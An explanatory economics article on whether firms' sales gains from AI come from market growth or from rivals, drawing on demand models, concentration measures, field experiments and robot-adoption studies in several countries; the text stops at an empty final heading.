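# Market growth or market share: where large firms' gains from AI come from

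## Market growth, market share and how to tell them apart

When a company starts using artificial intelligence and its sales then rise, the extra sales can come from two sources. Some may be purchases that customers would not otherwise have made from any seller, as when a shopper who would have given up on a confusing product page gets an answer from a chatbot and places an order. Economists call this market expansion. Other sales may be purchases that customers would otherwise have made from competitors, which economists call market-share capture or business stealing, though the latter term does not imply anything illegal.

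Sales from market expansion and sales taken from rivals look the same in a company's accounts, but expansion adds to total output while capture only moves revenue between companies. Adding up the winners' gains without subtracting the losers' losses therefore overestimates AI's effect on the economy. The issue matters most for large firms, meaning the largest in their industry. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) found that US listed companies that invested more in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster, and that the link was much stronger among companies that were already large. If those companies drew their new customers from smaller rivals, their gains reflect business moving between companies more than market growth.

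A company can also profit from AI without selling more, by cutting its costs or raising its prices. A larger market, a larger market share and a higher profit margin are therefore separate outcomes, and each can occur without the others.

### Markets, shares and concentration

A firm's market share is its sales divided by all sales in its market, so it depends on how the market is defined. Competition authorities define markets by what customers would accept as a substitute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, treats a market as an area of effective competition with product and geographic dimensions. In one test, officials imagine that a single company owns every product in a candidate group and ask whether it would raise a price, often by five percent. If so many customers would switch to products outside the group that the increase would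 be unprofitable, the group is too narrow. According to the guidelines, market boundaries are imprecise, and narrow markets can exist within broad ones.

Two statistics summarise how far a few firms dominate a market. The four-firm concentration ratio, or C4, is the combined share of the four largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of every firm's squared share, which gives big firms extra weight. In a market of five firms with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent, C4 is 90 percent and the HHI is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100, or 2,250. If the leader takes five percentage points from the runner-up, C4 stays at 90 percent because both firms are in the top four, but the HHI rises to 2,350. The HHI approaches zero in a market of many small firms and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800,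 according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*.

### One adopter and one rival

An adopter is a firm that uses or invests in AI. Researchers measure adoption in different ways, such as by the skills on employees' résumés or by scores for how far a company has progressed in adopting AI. Suppose an adopter and its only rival each sell 100 units and would have continued to do so without AI. The adopter's sales then rise to 110 units.

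| | Before | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter's sales | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Rival's sales | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Market total | 200 | 210 | 200 |
| Adopter's share | 50% | 52.4% | 55% |
| Gap between the two firms | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| HHI | 5,000 | 5,011 | 5,050 |

Case A is pure expansion and case B is pure capture. The adopter's share and the HHI rise in both cases, but the rival loses sales only in case B. C4 stays at 100 percent throughout because there are only two firms. A rising share or concentration index therefore doesn't prove that rivals lost sales.

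Sales and share can even move in opposite directions. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models a premium law firm facing a lower-priced challenger. In the model, a growing market can sustain the premium firm's hours of work while its share falls.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that both firms would have stayed at 100 without AI. Suppose instead that demand was rising and each firm would have reached 110 without AI. The adopter ends at 120 and the rival at 100. The market total is 220, the same as it would have been without AI, but the rival sells ten units fewer than it would have, so the adopter's gain is capture. A before-and-after chart would look like harmless expansion because the rival's sales never dropped. Telling the two apart requires a comparison with a world without AI, which nobody observes directly.

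### Why comparing adopters with non-adopters misleads

A common way to estimate the benefit of AI is to compare the growth of firms that adopted it with the growth of firms that did not. The adopter gains ten units in both cases. In case A the comparison gives 10, which is correct. In case B, where the market has not grown, it gives 20 because it adds the rival's loss of ten to the adopter's gain.

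Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, separate three quantities: the gap between adopters and non-adopters, the adopters' own gain, and the market-wide gain if every firm adopted. In case B, if the tool only moves customers between firms, both firms return to 100 once the rival buys it too, so the market-wide gain is zero. In case A, if the rival can also find ten new customers, the market-wide gain is ten per firm. In Minton and Mulligan's demand model, the adopters' own gain is an average of the gap and the market-wide gain, weighted by shares of spending. The example fits this model, since each firm starts with half the market and the adopter's gain of 10 is the average of 20 and 0 in case B and of 10 and 10 in case A.

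The adopter's size matters in this formula. If one small firm takes ten sales from 99 equal rivals, each rival loses about a tenth of a sale, so the measured gap of 10.1 is close to the firm's actual gain. The gap still doesn't show whether the market grew. A large adopter takes its sales from fewer or smaller rivals, so the comparison can be badly wrong about both the firm's gain and market growth.

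Another bias arises because firms with better growth prospects may be more likely to adopt a new technology, as Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) point out in *Competing with Robots*, so some of the gap between adopters and other firms would have opened anyway. Random assignment removes this bias but not the one from competition, because firms that don't receive the technology still compete with firms that do.

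### Evidence that can separate the two

To tell market growth from market share, an analyst needs total sales in the market, rivals' sales, and a credible estimate of what both would have been without AI. The cleanest way to get all three is to introduce AI in some whole markets, chosen at random, and not in others. Two experiments randomised across whole markets in this way, though neither tested AI, and their results were close to case A and case B.

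For *Growing Markets through Business Training for Female Entrepreneurs*, McKenzie and Puerto (2021) offered a five-day business course to randomly chosen women traders in 157 Kenyan markets, 64 of which got no training. According to their research note, three years later the women offered the course had weekly sales 13 percent higher than women in the untrained markets. Women in the treated markets who weren't offered the course had no significant loss in sales. Total sales in the treated markets were 14 percent higher, which is more than the trained women's gains would account for, so the estimate is probably somewhat noisy. The markets apparently grew because trained women attracted more customers by keeping more reliable opening hours and stocking a wider range of goods.

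Cai and Szeidl (2022), in *Indirect Effects of Access to Finance*, found something close to the reverse among 3,173 small firms in 78 markets in one Chinese city. Loan officers visited firms monthly to offer a new type of loan, reaching 80 percent of firms in some markets, half in others and none in the rest. Being visited raised a firm's sales by roughly 10 percent, while visits to all of its competitors lowered its sales by roughly 9 percent. On those figures, in a market where 80 percent of firms were visited, a visited firm sells about 3 percent more than it would have with no visits in the market, an unvisited firm sells about 7 percent less, and total sales are less than 1 percent higher. A researcher who compared visited and unvisited firms in that market would report a benefit of about 10 percent.

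Customers benefited, though, because the visited firms cut prices and improved their service. Cai and Szeidl estimate the loan's return to society at about 60 percent a year, with most of it going to consumers. Capture therefore isn't necessarily wasteful, even though it transfers revenue from one seller to another.

These were small traders in local bazaars, so the results are weak evidence of AI's effects among large corporations. The same design could in principle be used to study large corporations, but few researchers can do so because these firms' markets often span a country or more, leaving no unaffected market for comparison.

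The alternative is to track which products customers switch between. *Diversion and the Use of Second-Choice Data* (Mortimer, 2022) describes a measure called the diversion ratio, which is the fraction of buyers leaving a product after a price rise who switch to a given substitute. For small changes, the calculation also works in reverse, giving the fraction of a firm's added sales that came from a particular rival. That fraction is zero in case A and one in case B. Researchers estimate diversion ratios by asking car buyers for their second choice, or by removing a snack from office vending machines for a few weeks and recording what people buy instead. But price changes mostly move price-sensitive customers and quality changes mostly move quality-sensitive ones, so an AI tool that improves a product may draw customers from different rivals than one that makes it cheaper.

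Customer records can also contradict the expected answer. In *Market Expanding or Market Stealing Competition with Network Effects in Bikesharing*, Cao, Jin and colleagues separated an incumbent bike-sharing firm's old users from its new ones as a competitor arrived. The competitor took some old users, but new users more than made up for the loss, and the incumbent served more trips than before.

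### Where the simple accounting breaks down

A firm's new sales can come from another industry. If an online tutoring company uses AI to win students who would have bought printed study guides, the tutoring market has expanded and no rival tutor has lost a student. But if the market includes all study aids, the same sales count as capture. Because household budgets are finite, much of the expansion in a narrowly defined market would count as capture in a wide enough one. A claim about either therefore means little unless it specifies the market.

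An industry's revenue can also fall while quantity rises if the industry demand elasticity, meaning how strongly the total quantity bought responds to the average price, is low. For example, two farms might each sell 100 crates at $10. AI lets one of them grow 110, and buyers will take the extra crates only if the price drops to $9.25. The adopter's revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,017.50, while the other farm still sells 100 crates and its revenue falls to $925. Together they sell 10 more crates than before, but their total revenue falls from $2,000 to $1,942.50. If the second farm now adopts as well and the price falls to $8.50, each takes in $935, less than either did at the start. Minton and Mulligan use a case of this kind to show that the measured benefit of a technology can have the opposite sign from its effect on the whole industry's revenue.

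A firm can also increase its profit without selling more. A firm's markup is its price divided by the cost of producing one more unit. A firm that sells 100 units at $10, with a unit cost of $8, has a markup of 1.25 and earns $200 before overheads. If AI cuts the unit cost to $7, the markup rises to 1.43 and earnings rise to $300, with no change in sales or market share. Higher prices can also raise the markup and earnings, but a firm's average price can rise even when it hasn't raised its prices. In the law-firm model of *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, a shift in the mix of work can raise a firm's average rate even when no group of clients pays more.

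### What each kind of evidence can observe

Economic models contain all the quantities in the two-firm table, including a formula for rivals' losses, but their results depend on assumptions about how readily customers switch. Studies of robots and earlier information technology can use years of records, which in some countries cover most of an industry, so researchers can track rivals as well as adopters. However, it is unclear whether AI affects firms in the same way as robots.

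There is less data on AI itself. Babina and colleagues acknowledge that competitors' losses could offset the adopters' gains, and they test for this using industry totals, but only among firms in Compustat, a database of listed companies' accounts. Experiments within a single firm measure that firm's results precisely. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some customers of a large online retailer AI-assisted versions of its services and measured sales gains of up to 16.3 percent with prices held fixed, but they had no data on rival retailers' sales. Large firms' own accounts also leave out rivals' sales. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) examines outcomes such as profit margin, headcount and revenue per employee, none of which shows whether a sale came from market growth or from a competitor. Research on the structure of technology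 markets addresses a different question, whether an early lead tends to reinforce itself.

Concentration statistics cover rivals when they come from the Economic Census, the US government's five-yearly count of business activity. Researchers short of time often use Compustat instead. Decker and Williams (2023), in *A note on industry concentration measurement*, found that the correlation between concentration ratios from the two sources is generally below 0.2, partly because Compustat leaves out most private firms. The census is poorly timed for studying AI, because the tables in the U.S. Census Bureau's *New Economic Census Establishment and Firm Size Statistics Available* (2025) describe 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and the next count covers 2027.

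## What economic models predict when one firm or many adopt AI

In an economic model, how much of an AI adopter's sales growth comes from market growth rather than from rivals depends mainly on two assumptions about customers. The elasticity of substitution between firms measures how strongly customers switch between rivals when their relative prices change. The industry demand elasticity measures how much customers' total purchases change when prices change across the industry. If customers switch readily but buy about the same total amount whatever the price, the adopter's new sales come mostly from its rivals.

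### One firm cuts its costs

In a nested constant-elasticity demand system, customers first decide how much to buy from an industry based on its average price, then divide that amount between firms based on each firm's own price. Each stage has a constant elasticity. *Pricing-to-Market, Trade Costs, and International Relative Prices* (Atkeson and Burstein, 2007) used such a system to explain why exporters pass on only part of a change in their costs to foreign customers.

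Let σ (sigma) be the elasticity of substitution between firms and η (eta) the industry demand elasticity. If σ is 5, a firm whose price falls 1 percent relative to a rival's sells about 5 percent more units relative to that rival. If η is 2, a 1 percent fall in the industry's average price raises the total quantity bought by about 2 percent.

A firm with market share s now adopts AI and cuts the cost of producing one more unit by a fraction c. If its markup stays fixed, its price also falls by c. For a small cut, the proportional changes are:

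1. The adopter accounts for a share s of spending, so the industry's average price falls by sc.
2. Customers buy ηsc more from the industry and pay sc less per unit on average, so industry sales in dollars change by (η − 1)sc.
3. The adopter's price falls by (1 − s)c relative to the average. It gains σ(1 − s)c in units relative to the industry but earns (1 − s)c less on each, so its market share rises by (σ − 1)(1 − s)c.
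4. Each rival's price stays where it was, which makes it sc higher relative to the average, and the rival's market share falls by (σ − 1)sc.

A firm's sales change by the change in its share plus the change in industry sales. Adding the two gives:

- Adopter's sales: (σ − 1)(1 − s)c + (η − 1)sc
- Each rival's sales: −(σ − η)sc
- Industry sales: (η − 1)sc

Take an adopter with 30 percent of the market that cuts its costs by 10 percent, in an industry where σ is 5.

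| | η = 0.8 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter's sales | +27.4% | +31% |
| Each rival's sales | −12.6% | −9% |
| Industry sales | −0.6% | +3% |
| Industry quantity | +2.4% | +6% |

The formulas are approximations, and they somewhat understate the changes from a cut as large as 10 percent. With η at 0.8, the adopter gains 30.7 percent and each rival loses 14.2 percent.

Rivals lose sales in both columns, even though the industry grows in one of them. They would avoid a loss only if η were at least as large as σ, meaning that customers were at least as willing to come to the industry from elsewhere as to switch between firms inside it. When η is 0.8 and the industry has $1,000 million in sales, the adopter gains $82 million in sales while its rivals together lose $88 million. Customers spend $6 million less in total and still get 2.4 percent more of the product.

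Some of the adopter's extra units are capture, meaning sales that rivals would otherwise have made, and the rest are market expansion. With quantities valued at the original prices, the captured fraction is (1 − s)(σ − η) divided by σ(1 − s) + ηs. This is 79 percent when η is 0.8, and still 51 percent when η is 2 and customers respond strongly to lower prices.

This fraction is smaller for larger firms, because their rivals have fewer sales left to take. With η at 2 and a market share of 60 percent, it drops to 38 percent. But each rival loses more of its sales when the adopter is larger, because the loss is proportional to s. When the adopter has 60 percent of the market, each rival loses 18 percent of its sales, twice as much as when the adopter has 30 percent.

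A researcher who compared the adopter's growth with its rivals' would find a gap of 40 percentage points in both columns. The gap equals (σ − 1)c, which doesn't depend on η, so the researcher couldn't tell from it whether the industry grew. The adopter's own gain is the weighted average that Minton and Mulligan derived. With η at 0.8, it is 70 percent of the 40-point gap plus 30 percent of the −2 percent market-wide change that would occur if every firm adopted.

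The result is sensitive to σ, which depends on how narrowly the market is defined. Atkeson and Burstein set σ at 10 and η close to 1, for sectors narrower than the finest official product categories. They cite a survey that puts the elasticity of import demand at the sector level between 5 and 10. At their values, a firm with a 30 percent share takes about 86 percent of its extra unit sales from rivals, and industry revenue barely changes. Customers see the products in a broader market as less interchangeable, so a lower σ would suit that market better.

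### How much of the saving reaches customers

Fixed markups are a poor assumption for a large firm. When a tiny firm raises its price, it loses customers to the rest of the industry at the rate σ, but a large firm's price increase also raises the industry's average price, so its customers have fewer alternatives. In Atkeson and Burstein's model, a firm with market share s that sets its price while taking its rivals' prices as given faces an elasticity of σ(1 − s) + ηs. Its most profitable markup is this elasticity divided by one less than the elasticity.

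With σ at 5 and η at 0.8, a firm with a negligible share has a markup of 1.25, and a firm with 30 percent of the market has a markup of 1.36. If AI helps the larger firm gain share, its markup rises further, so it passes on only part of its cost saving. When its rivals are all small firms with fixed markups, a 10 percent cut in cost lowers its price by about 7.3 percent and raises its markup to 1.41. Its sales grow by 22 percent, compared with 31 percent if its own markup were fixed, and each rival loses 10 percent instead of 14. The adopter therefore takes more of its benefit as profit margin and less as market share than it would with a fixed markup. In Atkeson and Burstein's main version, firms choose quantities instead of prices, but markups still rise with market share.

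The company that supplies the AI may keep another part of the saving. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models AI as an input that a country's firms import from a supplier with market power. A fee for each use raises the adopter's cost of producing another unit. If AI saves 15 percent and the usage fee offsets 5 points of that, c in the formulas is 10 percent. A flat fee for access leaves c unchanged, but fewer firms can cover their fixed costs, so customers have fewer products to choose from. In the model, a monopoly supplier typically charges both fees, and capping one leads it to collect more through the other.

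### When every firm adopts

If every firm cuts its costs by the same fraction, no firm becomes cheaper relative to the others. Atkeson and Burstein point out that prices then move by the full change in costs, while market shares and markups stay constant. Industry sales change by (η − 1)c. In the example, the average price falls by 10 percent. With η at 2, customers buy 20 percent more and each firm's sales rise by 10 percent. With η at 0.8, customers buy 8 percent more, but each firm's sales fall by 2 percent.

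Firms still have a reason to adopt in that second case. Suppose a firm with 30 percent of the market does not adopt, while its rivals, which hold the other 70 percent, all do. It loses about (5 − 0.8) × 0.7 × 10 percent, or 29 percent of its sales, compared with 2 percent if it had adopted too. With fixed markups, gross profit is a constant fraction of sales, so when every firm adopts, customers get the whole saving and each firm makes slightly less profit than before, even ignoring what it paid for the AI.

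An early adopter's 27 or 31 percent gain lasts only while its rivals have higher costs. If they catch up, its share returns to 30 percent, and the lasting effects are lower prices and any extra quantity customers buy at those prices.

Gans (2022), in *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market*, models AI as a tool for predicting demand rather than as an ordinary cost cut. Prediction lets firms adjust inputs such as labour before customers arrive. In the short run, adoption makes supply respond more strongly to price, and average prices may rise or fall. Adoption lowers the profits of firms without AI when these adjustable inputs are important in production, and raises them otherwise. Non-adopters can therefore benefit from a competitor's AI, which the formulas above rule out when σ exceeds η. In the long run, adoption generally lowers prices and benefits consumers, as in the simpler model.

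### New products compared with cheaper old ones

A firm may use AI to improve its products instead of cutting the cost of making them. In the demand system above, improving an existing product has much the same effect as lowering its price, because customers get more for each dollar. But an additional product competes with the firm's other products as well as with those of its rivals.

Suppose an adopter with 30 percent of the market launches a product that takes 10 percent of industry sales. Customers value the wider choice about as much as a fall in the average price of 10/(σ − 1) percent, which is 2.5 percent when σ is 5. If η is 2, industry sales then rise by about 2.5 percent and each existing product loses about 7.5 percent of its sales. Of every $100 the new product brings in, roughly $25 is new to the industry, $52 comes from rivals and $23 comes from the adopter's older products.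 Marketers call this last part cannibalisation. It counts as neither expansion nor capture, because the adopter would have made those sales anyway.

A new product expands the market more when products are more distinctive. If σ is 3 instead of 5, half of the new product's sales are new to the industry. A product unlike anything on sale would effectively create its own industry and draw its revenue from the rest of customers' budgets.

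Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, estimated which kind of innovation has mattered most for growth, using records on all US private nonfarm businesses from 1983 to 2013. They concluded that most growth came from existing firms, and more from improving existing products than from adding new ones. Firms' improvements to their own products also appeared to matter more than creative destruction, in which one firm's innovation displaces another firm's product. The evidence for this last point is indirect: if firms had often displaced one another, more of them should have gained or lost very large numbers of jobs than did. A firm that improves only its own product can still take customers from its rivals.

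### Can firms adopt too much?

Sales that move between firms also affect whether companies invest too much in winning them. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, analysed this problem for firms deciding whether to enter a market. They define the business-stealing effect as a fall in existing firms' output when another firm enters. The entrant counts the whole profit on its sales as a gain. For society, the profit on sales taken from rivals is not a gain, because the rivals would have earned it, while the entrant's set-up cost uses up real resources. If products are identical and price exceeds the cost of another unit, too many firms enter. (Because firms come in whole numbers, there can also be one too few.)

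Far more firms can enter a market than would be best for society. Mankiw and Whinston model a market with a straight-line demand curve and constant unit costs, where each firm chooses its output given what the others produce. If N* is the best number of firms for society and N is the number that enter, then (N + 1)² = (N* + 1)³. When three firms would be best, seven enter, and when eight would be best, 26 enter. The loss to society is 7.8 percent of the largest possible benefit from the market in the first case. It is only 3.8 percent in the second, where there are more surplus firms but set-up costs are lower. The loss disappears as set-up costs approach zero, provided that competition pushes prices down to cost.

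Product variety has the opposite effect. An entrant with a distinctive product benefits customers by more than it can charge them, so too few firms may enter. Mankiw and Whinston show that either effect can be larger, depending on the form of demand and how firms compete.

Their paper is about entry, but the argument also applies to AI if adoption has a fixed cost. Suppose a tool only moves ten sales from a rival to the adopter, at a profit of $2 each, and customers are no better off. The adopter would pay up to $20 for a tool that is worth nothing to society.

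A tool that cuts costs is different because customers share the benefit. In the $1,000 million industry with η at 0.8, suppose every firm has a markup of 1.25 and so keeps 20 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales. The adopter's gross profit rises by about $16 million and its rivals' falls by about $18 million, but customers save about $30 million. Society gains roughly $29 million before the cost of adoption, but the firm would pay at most about $16 million for the tool. It might therefore turn down a tool that is worth more to society than it costs, even though most of the firm's added volume would be captured from rivals. Whether firms adopt too much depends on what customers gain as well as on where the sales come from.

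### Firms that choose whether to adopt

The examples so far take as given which firms adopt. When adoption has a fixed cost, large firms have an advantage because they can spread it over more sales. *Not a Typical Firm* (Hubmer and Restrepo, 2023) models firms that pay fixed costs to automate tasks. As equipment gets cheaper, large firms automate more tasks while the typical firm still relies mainly on labour. *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Firooz, Liu and Wang, 2022) similarly finds that larger firms pay the fixed cost of adopting robots, become more productive and expand, which raises concentration.

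Market concentration might first rise and then fall as AI spreads, according to the model in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026). The model has a fixed number of producers, which make distinct goods and differ in productivity. More productive firms are larger, face customers who are less sensitive to price and charge higher markups. A firm can produce with ordinary labour alone, or it can pay a fixed cost to also use AI and workers with AI skills. AI suppliers make the technology from data and energy, and new suppliers enter until entry is no longer profitable.

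The fixed cost represents expenses such as reorganising production, securing data and training staff. Firooz and colleagues assume that it rises in proportion to a firm's productivity. But profit rises faster than productivity. In the earlier fixed-markup example with σ at 5, a small firm that is 10 percent more productive than another earns about 46 percent more gross profit, while its adoption cost would be only 10 percent higher. Firms therefore adopt AI only if they are above a certain size.

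Two things happen when AI becomes cheaper or better:

- Firms that already use AI produce more cheaply and expand. These are the large firms, so their market share grows. The paper calls this the AI-usage channel.
- The threshold falls, and some smaller firms find AI worth the fixed cost. Their costs drop too, and they win back share from the large firms. The paper calls this the AI-adoption channel.

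When AI is expensive, few firms are close to finding it worthwhile, so the usage channel dominates and concentration rises. As AI gets cheaper, more small firms adopt it and the adoption channel dominates instead. Concentration, which the paper measures as the share of sales made by the largest 10 percent of firms, peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. The large firms' lead then shrinks as others adopt, a less extreme version of the contrast between one adopter and many.

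A fall in the fixed cost of adoption produces a similar hump for a different reason. The fall makes little difference to firms that already use AI, so nearly all of the effect comes from new adopters. The first new adopters are in the top 10 percent, so their growth raises that group's share. Later adopters are smaller, and their growth reduces it. The position of the peak probably depends partly on measuring the top 10 percent, because adopters can't come from outside that group until more than 10 percent of firms have adopted. In the model, the share of the top 1 percent also follows a hump.

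Total output in the model rises as AI improves, so small firms could lose share during the first phase without selling less, and large firms could keep growing in the second phase. The paper reports shares and total output but not the sales of non-adopters, so its results don't show how much of the large firms' gains came from market growth and how much from taking sales from competitors.

### Why markups can rise while concentration falls

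How markups change depends on why AI spreads. If AI becomes cheaper or more productive, adopters' costs fall and they keep part of the saving as a higher markup. In Firooz and colleagues' model, the sales-weighted average markup then rises at every level of adoption. Past the peak in concentration, the largest firms lose share to smaller adopters while the average markup keeps rising. An observer who looked only at concentration would conclude that competition was getting stronger, even though rising markups would suggest the opposite.

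If AI spreads because adoption gets easier, incumbents' production costs barely change. The average markup rises while the new adopters are large firms with high markups, then falls as smaller firms with lower markups adopt AI and gain share. The authors think cheaper AI has been the main force so far because, in their regressions on US industries, increases in AI hiring went with rising markups both before and after 2019, while the link with concentration faded.

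### How well the model fits

Firooz and colleagues took some of the model's numbers from earlier research and assumed others. They chose the remaining five so that the model would come close to five features of the US economy.

| Feature | US data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| AI jobs as a share of all jobs | 2.56% | 2.56% |
| Growth in AI jobs relative to the fall in AI's price | 0.125 | 0.128 |
| Firms using AI | 18% | 15.2% |
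| Share of employees who work at firms using AI | 32% | 33.8% |
| Pay of skilled workers relative to others | 1.65 | 1.61 |

Some of these figures are rough stand-ins. The data on AI jobs come from online job postings, and the price of AI is the relative price of graphics processors, which fell by an estimated factor of about 43 between 2010 and 2025. The pay figure compares workers with a bachelor's degree to those who finished only high school, and assumes that AI skills earn a similar premium.

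Firooz and colleagues predict that concentration is likely to fall as AI spreads further, but adoption is only slightly past the level at which concentration peaks in their model. The calibrated model has an adoption rate of 15.2 percent, almost exactly at that peak, compared with 18 percent in the data. The Census Bureau's measure had reached 19.8 percent by late April 2026, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*. If concentration actually peaked at 25 percent adoption instead of 15, the model's mechanism would imply that concentration is still rising. The prediction also depends on how adoption is defined, since a survey of executives that Firooz and colleagues cite put use at about 70 percent of firms, far beyond the peak.

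In the basic version, firms sell their data to AI suppliers but can't use it to improve their own AI. A variant lets them do both, which should favour large firms because they generate more data. Concentration still rises and then falls, and markups follow the same patterns as before. This is some evidence that the rise and fall doesn't depend on excluding firms' use of their own data, although the variant was solved with only one setting for how much that data matters. The data advantage also appears all at once, so the variant can't show a feedback loop building up over years.

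In the model of Firooz and colleagues, firms produce too little with AI. A subsidy of about 3 percent of adopters' revenue would do the most good, with a benefit equivalent to 0.35 percent more consumption. Firms with high markups produce less than would be best for society, and the subsidy leads them to produce more. It also draws in smaller adopters, so the largest firms' share falls even though they receive the subsidy too. In the variant with firms' own data, the best subsidy is 4 percent.

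These results have substantial limits. The paper is labeled an incomplete draft, and its model is static. The model compares economies that have already adjusted to cheaper or more expensive AI and leaves out the years of adjustment. It therefore doesn't account for the possibility that a large firm could use an early lead to buy up competitors or lock in customers before smaller firms adopt AI.

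The number of goods producers is also fixed. Start-ups can't enter with AI-based products and small firms can't close, so the business stealing that Mankiw and Whinston describe can't change the number of firms. Each producer is tiny compared with the whole economy, unlike the firm with 30 percent of a market in the earlier example. The top 10 percent is a large group of such producers, so its share could fall while the leading two or three firms in an industry pulled further ahead.

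## What robots and information technology did to adopters and their rivals

Companies adopted industrial robots and business software long before chatbots, so researchers can follow adopters and their rivals through years of tax, customs and survey records. These are the best-measured cases of firms adopting a technology and growing, possibly by taking business from competitors. They are not evidence about AI itself, however. Robots mainly make existing products cheaper, for example, whereas Babina and colleagues link AI investment to new products.

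### Robots in France

In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu and colleagues studied firms that bought robots and their competitors. They followed 55,390 French manufacturers that were active from 2010 to 2015, and identified robot purchases from customs records, tax files, a government survey and suppliers' client lists. Only 598 firms bought robots in that period, but they accounted for about 20 percent of manufacturing employment. Large firms were far more likely to adopt robots. Twelve of the 21 firms with more than 5,000 workers bought them, compared with 37 of the 34,280 firms with ten workers or fewer.

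The study compares each adopter's growth over the five years with that of non-adopters in the same narrowly defined industry, adjusting for differences in initial size, productivity and location.

| Adopters' change relative to non-adopters | Every firm counts equally | Firms weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +14% | +12% |
| Value added | +20% | +9% |
| Hours worked | +11% | +5% |
| Labour share of value added | −4.3 points | −2.7 points |

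About 70 percent of the adopters had 250 workers or fewer, so the first column mostly describes small and mid-sized firms. The second column gives more weight to the largest firms. In that column, sales grew almost as much as in the first, but value added, which is sales minus purchases of materials and services, grew only half as much. The labour share, the fraction of value added that goes to wages, fell, but profit margins didn't necessarily rise by the same amount, because the rest of value added also has to cover the cost of the robots.

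Adopters apparently passed some of their savings on to customers. In the longer version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues used customs records and found that adopters' export prices fell by 1 to 6 percent relative to other exporters', though most of these estimates are imprecise.

To measure the effect on rivals, the researchers calculated the share of each firm's market held by robot adopters. For example, two firms might both mainly make plastic pipes, but one also sells car parts, where many competitors have robots, and the other also sells toys, where few do. If the first firm shrinks relative to the second, competition from robot adopters is a plausible reason. With firms weighted by employment, a 10-percentage-point rise in adoption by competitors was associated with a 2.5 percent fall in a firm's employment and a 2.1 percent fall in its value added. The evidence that rivals lost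 business is weaker than the evidence that they cut jobs, because the value-added estimate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points and is compatible with no loss.

Accounting for competitors' adoption also lowers the adopters' estimated employment gain from 5.4 to 3.5 percent, because the simpler comparison included rivals' losses in that gain.

Acemoglu and colleagues then added the two effects together. Adopters employ 20 percent of the workers in the sample, so their 3.5 percent employment gain raises total employment by 0.7 percent, while the losses at competing firms lower it by 3.9 percent. On these estimates, a 20-percentage-point increase in adoption is associated with 3.2 percent lower industry employment.

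The size of that decline is uncertain. The estimate shrinks to 1.2 percent when the comparison uses broader industry groups. Direct comparisons between industries with more and fewer robots give declines of 1.4 to 2.9 percent, none statistically distinguishable from zero at the 95 percent level. None of the estimates includes any jobs that cheaper manufactured goods created elsewhere in the economy.

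### Why fewer jobs need not mean fewer sales

The French industry result concerns jobs, so it does not rule out growth in industry sales. Robots let firms produce more with fewer workers. If an industry's sales rise by 5 percent and its sales per worker rise by 10 percent, its employment falls by about 4.5 percent.

The paper gives no matching total for sales. Applying its method to value added suggests that adopters raised the industry total by about 1.6 percent and rivals' losses lowered it by about 3.3 percent, a net fall of 1.7 percent. But the margin of error on the estimate for rivals alone is almost plus or minus 5 percentage points, so these data are too imprecise to show whether the industry's value added grew or shrank.

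A model in the appendix shows how an adopter can gain jobs while total employment falls. Automating a task saves money if a worker costs more than a machine that does the same thing. The adopter hires more people relative to its rivals only if this saving is large enough to win many new customers. Total employment rises only if the saving is larger still. In between, the adopter expands its workforce relative to its rivals' while the total shrinks. The range is

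1/[(σ − 1)(1 − θ)] < π < 1/[(1 + ε)(1 − θ)]

Here π is the natural logarithm of the worker's cost divided by the machine's cost, and θ is the initial extent of automation. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution between firms, and ε measures how strongly the supply of capital responds to its price. With σ at 5, θ at one third and ε at 1, the range for π is 0.375 to 0.75, so a worker costs between about 1.5 and 2.1 times as much as the machine. The model's equations imply that total output rises throughout this range unless the supply of labour is extremely responsive to wages.

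### Rivals in other countries

Dutch firms show a similar pattern. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, used data from 2009 to 2020 and found that adopters' output rose by roughly 15 percent and their employment by 4 percent compared with similar non-adopters. Employment fell at competing firms.

The Dutch data also suggest that lost customers may not fully explain why rivals cut jobs. Adopters hire more people for work that robots can't do, which appears to raise pay for such workers across the industry. At firms without robots, a typical (one-standard-deviation) increase in competitors' adoption raised these workers' hourly wages by about 3 percent. A rival that has to pay its engineers more might shrink even if it keeps all its customers.

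The Spanish evidence bears more directly on sales because it includes rivals' output. In *Robots and Firms*, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020) used a survey that covered about 1,900 manufacturers a year between 1990 and 2016. Firms that later bought robots were already larger and more productive than others, so they reweighted the comparison group to resemble these firms. Compared with that group, adopters increased their output by 20 to 25 percent within four years. When robot users' share of industry sales rose from zero to one half, firms without robots lost about 10 percent of their jobs and 11 to 13 percent of their output, compared with what they would otherwise have had.

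In the simplest version of the Spanish estimates, that same change leaves adopters with about 11 percent more output and non-adopters with about 11 percent less. Since each group has half of the sales, the two changes roughly cancel, which would mean that almost all of the adopters' gain came from non-adopters. This calculation is fragile, because when Koch and colleagues replaced robot users' share of sales with the number of robots in each industry, the estimated losses at non-adopters were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

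*Robots and Work* reports a similar pattern in US manufacturing between 2010 and 2022. Employment rose by 15 percent at plants that adopted robots relative to matched plants that didn't, while non-adopters lost workers, and the effect on industry employment was negligible.

### When the rivals are abroad

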